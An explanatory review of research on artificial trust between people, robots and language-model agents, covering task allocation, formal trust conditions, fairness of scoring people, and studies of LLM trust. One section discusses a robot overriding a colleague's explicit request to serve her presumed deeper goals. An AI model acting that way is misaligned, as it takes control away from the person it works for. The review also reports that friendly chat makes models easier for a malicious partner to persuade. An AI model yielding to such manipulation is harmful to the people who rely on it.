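Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2022) used artificial trust to divide work between people and robots. Suppose a robot and its human colleague must each unload one of two pallets, one of 23-kilo boxes and the other of glassware. The robot estimates its own chance of success at 0.95 with the boxes and 0.7 with the glassware, and hers at 0.4 and 0.9. If the robot takes the boxes and she takes the glassware, the chance that both succeed is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. If they swap, it is 0.28.

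This calculation leaves out what the colleague wants to do. *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person's willingness depends partly on the task itself. People may choose a task because they like it, it is nearby or they have seen it before. In the group's earlier research, people sometimes chose mainly by preference or expected effort. The group also found that people became less willing to collaborate after a machine malfunctioned. A robot that drops a box may therefore make its colleague less reliable, and the robot would be wrong to record the change as her fault.

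Centeio Jorge and colleagues proposed an experiment in which a person and a software agent rescue victims in a simulated disaster. One version of the agent ignores the person's preferences. Another gives people the tasks they like most and does the ones they like least. A third also shows them the planned division of work before the first mission. The designers still have to decide what the agent should maximise, since satisfaction, safety and performance may call for different divisions of work. In the warehouse, if the colleague preferred lifting the heavy boxes, the division she liked best would be the one most likely to fail.

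### When trust is right on both sides

In a team, the person's trust in the machine has to be accurate too. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, define this condition formally. They treat trust as a belief about trustworthiness:

T(x, y) = Bₓ(TW_y(x))

Here T(x, y) is *x*'s trust in *y*, Bₓ is what *x* believes, and TW_y(x) is how trustworthy *y* is towards *x*. Trustworthiness depends on *x* as well as *y*, because someone may be more reliable for one partner than for another.

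Their example is a car that either a person or a software agent can drive. The person normally drives, following the agent's instructions, and the agent takes over when it recognises danger. In the table, *a* is the agent and *h* is the human driver.

| Condition | Meaning in the car |
|---|---|
| Bₐ(TWₕ(a)) = TWₕ(a) | The agent's trust in the driver matches how well she drives and follows its instructions. |
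| Bₕ(TWₐ(h)) = TWₐ(h) | The driver's trust in the agent matches how well it drives and instructs her. |
| Bₐ(Bₕ(TWₐ(h))) = Bₕ(TWₐ(h)) | The agent is right about how much the driver trusts it. |
| Bₐ(TWₐ(h)) = TWₐ(h) | The agent is right about its own trustworthiness. |

Mutual trust is appropriate when the agent's trust in the driver and the driver's trust in the agent are both accurate. The agent needs the other two beliefs, about how reliable it is and how much the driver trusts it, to notice and correct a mismatch. For example, if it knows that 90% of its instructions are sound and correctly believes that the driver expects only 60% to be, it can start giving reasons for them.

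(Two inequalities in the paper instead compare the agent's trustworthiness with the driver's, and treat a difference as a sign of too much or too little trust. That test does not work. If the agent drives safely 99% of the time and the driver 95%, each can still be exactly right about the other.)

Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest that an agent should trust a person more if she trusts it, because she is then more likely to follow its instructions. Alhaji and colleagues suggest that the agent should often trust such a person less, because people who trust a robot highly may rely on it too much and take risks. Both suggestions make sense if they concern different tasks. A driver who trusts the agent completely is more likely to turn left when it tells her to, and less likely to notice that it is sending her down a closed road. The agent should therefore trust her more to follow instructions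 and less to catch its mistakes.

To estimate the driver's trustworthiness, the agent takes a weighted sum of its beliefs about her ability, benevolence and integrity. This sum can hide a serious weakness. With equal weights, a driver who scores 1 for ability, 1 for integrity and 0 for benevolence gets 0.67 overall, even if her lack of benevolence makes her ignore everything the agent tells her. Multiplying the scores, as in Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, would give 0.

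The measure of integrity is also doubtful. Centeio Jorge and colleagues define it as how closely the driver's priorities match the agent's, so a driver who puts speed before safety would get a perfect integrity score from an agent that does the same. When the agent doesn't know the driver's priorities, it averages what other agents report about her integrity.

It is hard to test whether an agent meets these conditions, because a person's actual trustworthiness is hard to measure. Tielman and colleagues add that people do much of their work out of a machine's sight, and that a single action rarely reveals benevolence or integrity. They suggest judging artificial trust by how well the machine's decisions turn out. This is practical, but a team can do well even if the machine is wrong about people. For example, if a robot underestimates its colleague only at jobs the robot does better, the mistake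 doesn't change its decisions.

### The robot's trust in itself

Misreading a person matters more when a robot departs from what they asked for in order to serve their deeper goals. In *Investigating Adjustable Social Autonomy in Human Robot Interaction*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2021) argue that the robot must therefore assess its own skill at understanding people. In their simulation, a robot learns how far to trust its perception and its model of the user as both gradually get worse. They designed the experiment to show that such a robot can keep its user highly satisfied despite this decline.

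Suppose the colleague asks the robot to unload a pallet, but the robot thinks she would prefer it moved to the next bay. Moving it is worth 10 if the robot has read her correctly and −4 if it has not. Doing exactly what she asked is worth 6. The robot should move the pallet only if the probability that it has read her correctly is above about 0.71. At 0.9, moving the pallet is worth 8.6 on average. If a dirty camera lowers the true probability to 0.6, moving it is worth only 4.4, but a robot that still trusts its reading at 0.9 will move the pallet anyway.

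To correct its trust in itself, the robot has to find out when it has misread someone. A simulation can provide this information after every job, but a real colleague may move the pallet back without saying anything.

In *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022) also let a robot attribute beliefs and goals to people quickly from their roles or from stereotypes, as people do with each other. These shortcuts help when the robot knows nothing else about someone, but they can lead it to judge a new colleague by what others did.

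### Is it fair to score people?

Tielman and colleagues report two common worries about artificial trust. One is that machines will class people as untrustworthy, and the other is that machines will ignore or overrule people they distrust.

A low score can also prevent someone from improving it. Suppose a new colleague fails with three of her first four pallets because the lift is broken. Her beta estimate is 0.33, well below the robot's break-even point of about 0.611, so the robot stops giving her pallets. Five successes in a row would raise her estimate above that point, but she can't have any successes without pallets. A robot that separated internal from external trust would have attributed her failures to the lift.

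Alhaji and colleagues answer that they aim to allow for human errors, not to judge anyone's behaviour or performance. Allowing for errors is a good reason for a robot to slow down when a battery looks out of place. But once the robot has stored a score, a manager could use it to decide whom to dismiss, whatever the designers intended.

Gathering the evidence can be intrusive too. In Centeio Jorge and colleagues' car example, the agent could watch how the driver speeds and brakes, how often she gets distracted and which instructions she ignores. It could also use reports of her past accidents. More of this information would improve its estimate but leave her less privacy.

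Many decisions need much less information. Tielman and colleagues give the example of a machine that needs help and can ask either an idle person nearby or a busy one far away. It only has to know who is free, and it can delete this information afterwards. For decisions that need a longer record, a designer could have the machine score people separately for each task, count old failures less over time, and sometimes give people with low scores a job where failure does little harm.

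People could also see and correct what the machine believes about them. Centeio Jorge and colleagues proposed an experiment in which participants can change the preferences that the agent has attributed to them. But Tielman and colleagues point out that there is little research on how a machine should explain to people its opinion of them, and that hearing "I don't trust you" could damage the working relationship.

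They also suggest that in morally sensitive situations, a machine should err towards trusting people too much. This protects people's authority over machines, but it is not always safer. In the case of the misplaced battery, too much trust would lead to the accident that Alhaji and colleagues want to prevent.

### What language models say about trust

Researchers can test whether a language-model agent trusts a partner by asking the agent, examining the model's internal activity, or watching what the agent does. These methods can give different results.

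*Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* tested whether models can discuss trust sensibly. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Gemma 2 read five conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student. The models' instructions explained Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory in terms of willingness, competence and safety. After each conversation, they described each person's goals, assessed the trust between the two and suggested how to improve it.

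The paper's first author then compared the answers with her own and scored them from 0 to 3 on each of five points. For the first conversation, GPT-4o scored 14 out of 15 and the other three scored 10 to 12. For the fourth, in which the student had missed a second deadline, those three scored 9 or 10. GPT-4o also credited the professor with advice he had never given.

In another test, a model played a professor who wanted to recruit a student. It planned to reply warmly (willingness), describe the professor's research (competence) and explain the admissions process (safety). The pilot suggests that a model can apply a theory of trust when its instructions explain it, though the scores depend on one person's judgement. But a model can describe the trust between two people, or plan how to win it, without trusting anyone.

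Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, compared what models say about their trust in a partner with what they do. They paired each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 with a copy of itself, and tried to make one copy trust the other. In some versions the two chatted for three turns, or the truster received a friendly conversation that the researchers had written. In others its instructions described an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration. The researchers then measured trust in three ways:

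- *Questionnaire.* The truster answered 18 questions from a scale that psychologists use for close relationships, such as whether its partner behaved consistently.
- *Investment games.* The truster decided how much of a budget to hand over, with budgets up to $100,000.
- *Persuasion.* The partner argued against the truster's usual answer to a disputed question, or to a question about which of two politicians had done more good. The arguments were the same whether or not the researchers had tried to build trust.

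Every method of building trust made the models significantly easier to persuade, but their questionnaire answers and investments did not follow the same pattern. After friendly conversation, GPT-4o expressed much more trust in its partner but invested hardly any more. DeepSeek's questionnaire answers barely changed, yet it was especially easy to persuade after a chat, and it invested less when the stakes were high. Across about two dozen versions of the trust-building methods, the correlations between the three kinds of measure ranged from low to strongly negative.

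Some disagreement between the measures is reasonable, because trust depends on the task. Someone may believe a friend about history and still not lend him $100,000. A strongly negative correlation is harder to explain this way. Besides trust, the persuasion test may measure the models' tendency to agree with people, which Buyl and colleagues suspect also affects the questionnaire.

In all the tests, the partner had done nothing to earn trust except chat pleasantly or appear in a description. A truster that relied on evidence would have had little reason to change its mind. The results therefore suggest that designers should not use a model's stated trust to predict how easily a malicious partner could mislead it.

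### What a model represents

*Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* examined the internal activity of a language model to find out which human theory of trust best matches how the model represents trust. It used GPT-J-6B, a small, old model whose internal activity anyone can examine.

The researchers had GPT-4o write short stories about two colleagues, Katherine and Alice. Katherine trusts Alice in 100 stories and distrusts her in another 100. The researchers fed the stories to GPT-J, averaged its internal activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting 4,096 numbers represent the direction of "trust" inside the model. They did the same for related concepts, such as competence and willingness.

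They compared pairs of concepts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They counted a similarity above 0.6 as strong because only about a fifth of the pairs in a set of general emotional concepts exceeded it.

| Theory | Average similarity of its concepts to trust | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | 0.73 | 8 of 10 |
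| Marsh | 0.70 | 7 of 9 |
| McAllister | 0.67 | 4 of 5 |
| McKnight | 0.66 | 5 of 6 |
| Mayer and colleagues | 0.45 | 5 of 9 |

Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory ranked first, with high similarities for willingness (0.89) and competence (0.85). But its lead was small, and fulfilment (0.43) and dependence (0.18), two concepts central to the theory, scored low.

The theory of Mayer and colleagues came last mainly because of two concepts, risk (−0.85) and benevolence (−0.14). Without them, its average would be about 0.72, close to the top theory's. Alice's kindness is, oddly, slightly negatively related to Katherine's trust in her, which is a reason to doubt that the method captures what these words mean to people.

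Even a perfect match would show only that the model represents the concept of trust, not that it trusts anyone. The stories concern Katherine's trust in Alice, and GPT-J had no goal that depended on either of them. The researchers also did not test whether these directions affect how a model treats a partner.

### What agents pay to check

A third approach is to observe whether an agent spends resources to check its partner's work. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) did this with a game in which four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent knows only one part. For the other parts, it sees which teammates have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

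In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to examine a puzzle and solve it, or enter the password. A correct password lets everyone escape, while a wrong one kills the agent that entered it. If nobody enters a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three agents ran on the model being tested. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could control when it made mistakes.

Some models tend to check more than others, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

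| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, four models cut their checks by about 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut them by less, and the small drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be due to chance. A mistake in the first game kept Gemini 3.1 Pro checking about as much as if it had no memory, but made no difference to Sonnet's total.

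Trust could also decline after it had formed. When the partner failed twice after three reliable games, Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when the partner never failed.

Models also differed in which partners they checked. After a partner made a mistake in the first game, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at that partner, compared with 7% when it had no memory. Opus and Sonnet kept checking the whole team and directed about a quarter of their checks at the partner that had failed.

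Trust recovered more slowly than it formed, and for most models checking did not return to its lowest level within the eleven games. After two mistakes in a row, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner, but only 24% when the same number of mistakes were far apart. Chen points out that an agent that only counted mistakes would not behave this way. The behavior can still be a sensible response to evidence, because two failures in a row may mean that something has broken, while two scattered failures look more like bad luck.

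These results come closer to showing trust than questionnaire answers do, because each check uses a coin and skipping one can be fatal. The agents' explanations also fitted their choices. For example, one Opus agent justified not checking by citing "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in earlier games.

However, the totals include checks on every teammate. Multiplying the totals by the share of checks aimed at the scripted partner gives a rough estimate of how much of the drop involved that partner. Opus's checks fell by 3.5 per game, and about 1.0 of that drop involved the partner. GPT-5.1's fell by 2.4, and only about 0.1 of that did. Much of what the models learned may therefore have been that the team as a whole was reliable, or that the game usually went well.

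Chen defines trust by behaviour and makes no claim about the agents' inner beliefs. Tielman and colleagues advise against using behavioural measures when trust is defined as an attitude.

In every scenario where the partner made mistakes, the model that formed trust fastest scored best and the model that never formed trust scored worst. The penalty for indecision caused 99% of the deaths of the model that never formed trust. This result depends on the game, which penalizes a team for waiting, and checking everything might have been the better policy under different rules.

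### Choosing when to rely

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents a benchmark of 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about a partner who may fail. The agent might have to delegate a job, pay for a test, help the partner or take over. The instructions state all the relevant probabilities, penalties and fees, so the best choice can be calculated exactly. A decision is correct if it minimizes the expected total cost over the rest of the scenario.

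| Model | Decisions correct | Scenarios with all three correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% |

The weaker models often reacted to evidence in the right direction but chose too much protection. In one pair of scenarios, the best choice was to keep the basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to one that rewarded performance after the partner failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

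Many models also paid for tests they did not need. Sonnet bought a test in 29 of 32 scenarios where the best first step was not to test anyone, and Gemini did so in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved the later decisions. Castelfranchi and Falcone's rule about gathering evidence is meant to prevent this mistake.

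But the same models sometimes missed what they could learn by working with a partner. In one scenario, an agent could reserve the routes that two advisers recommended, or rely on one adviser. Reserving both had a slightly lower expected loss at first (1.837 against 1.860), but the agent would then learn only whether at least one route had worked. By relying on one adviser, it would learn whether that adviser was any good, which lowered the total expected loss from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 scenarios of this kind, Sol made the better first choice every time, Sonnet once and Haiku never.

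Better beliefs did not always lead to better choices. Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states in 24 special scenarios. Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Knowing about a partner and acting on that knowledge were separate skills, as they were for the hard bargainers in TASMAN, who had usually identified the saboteur.

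Sol's results show that a language model can make nearly perfect decisions about reliance when it knows the rules, but in most real work it would have to estimate the probabilities itself. The benchmark also starts every scenario afresh, so a model could get every decision right by calculating the odds each time, without holding a lasting attitude towards any partner.

### How to find a stable attitude

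None of these studies measures one agent's statements, internal activity and choices with the same partner and task. To do so, researchers could have a language-model agent work for several weeks with Vera, who is able but often unwilling, and Tom, who is willing but often too slow. If the agent has a stable attitude towards each of them, it should pass several tests.

The agent's view of Vera should change when she starts or neglects a pallet, but not when she makes pleasant conversation. It should stay the same when a question is reworded or the agent is given an unrelated task. It should guide new decisions, so that the agent offers Vera a reason to start and brings Tom a lifting aid. If the lorry is cancelled, the agent should still predict what Vera will do but stop making plans that depend on her, because trust in the cognitive sense depends on a goal.

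These tests may still not show whether the attitude *causes* the choices. To find out, researchers would have to change the attitude and keep everything else the same. Many agents keep written notes between tasks, as the agents in Chen's game did. If researchers swapped the notes on Vera and Tom, an agent guided by its notes should start to treat each person as it had treated the other.

Researchers could also intervene inside the model. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* suggests steering a model's behaviour by adding directions, like the one for trust, to its activations. If researchers added the trust direction while the agent was deciding about Vera, the agent should check her less and Tom as much as before. If it became more agreeable towards everyone, the direction would represent something like general friendliness rather than trust.

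An agent might pass every test only when it has its notes. The attitude would then belong to the whole system, not to the language model alone. That would be enough for the cognitive view, which defines a belief by its function, but not for philosophers who think trust requires feeling. The notes would also be useful because an engineer could read why the robot had stopped giving Vera pallets, and Vera could correct any mistakes. But they should first check that the notes actually guide the robot's choices.
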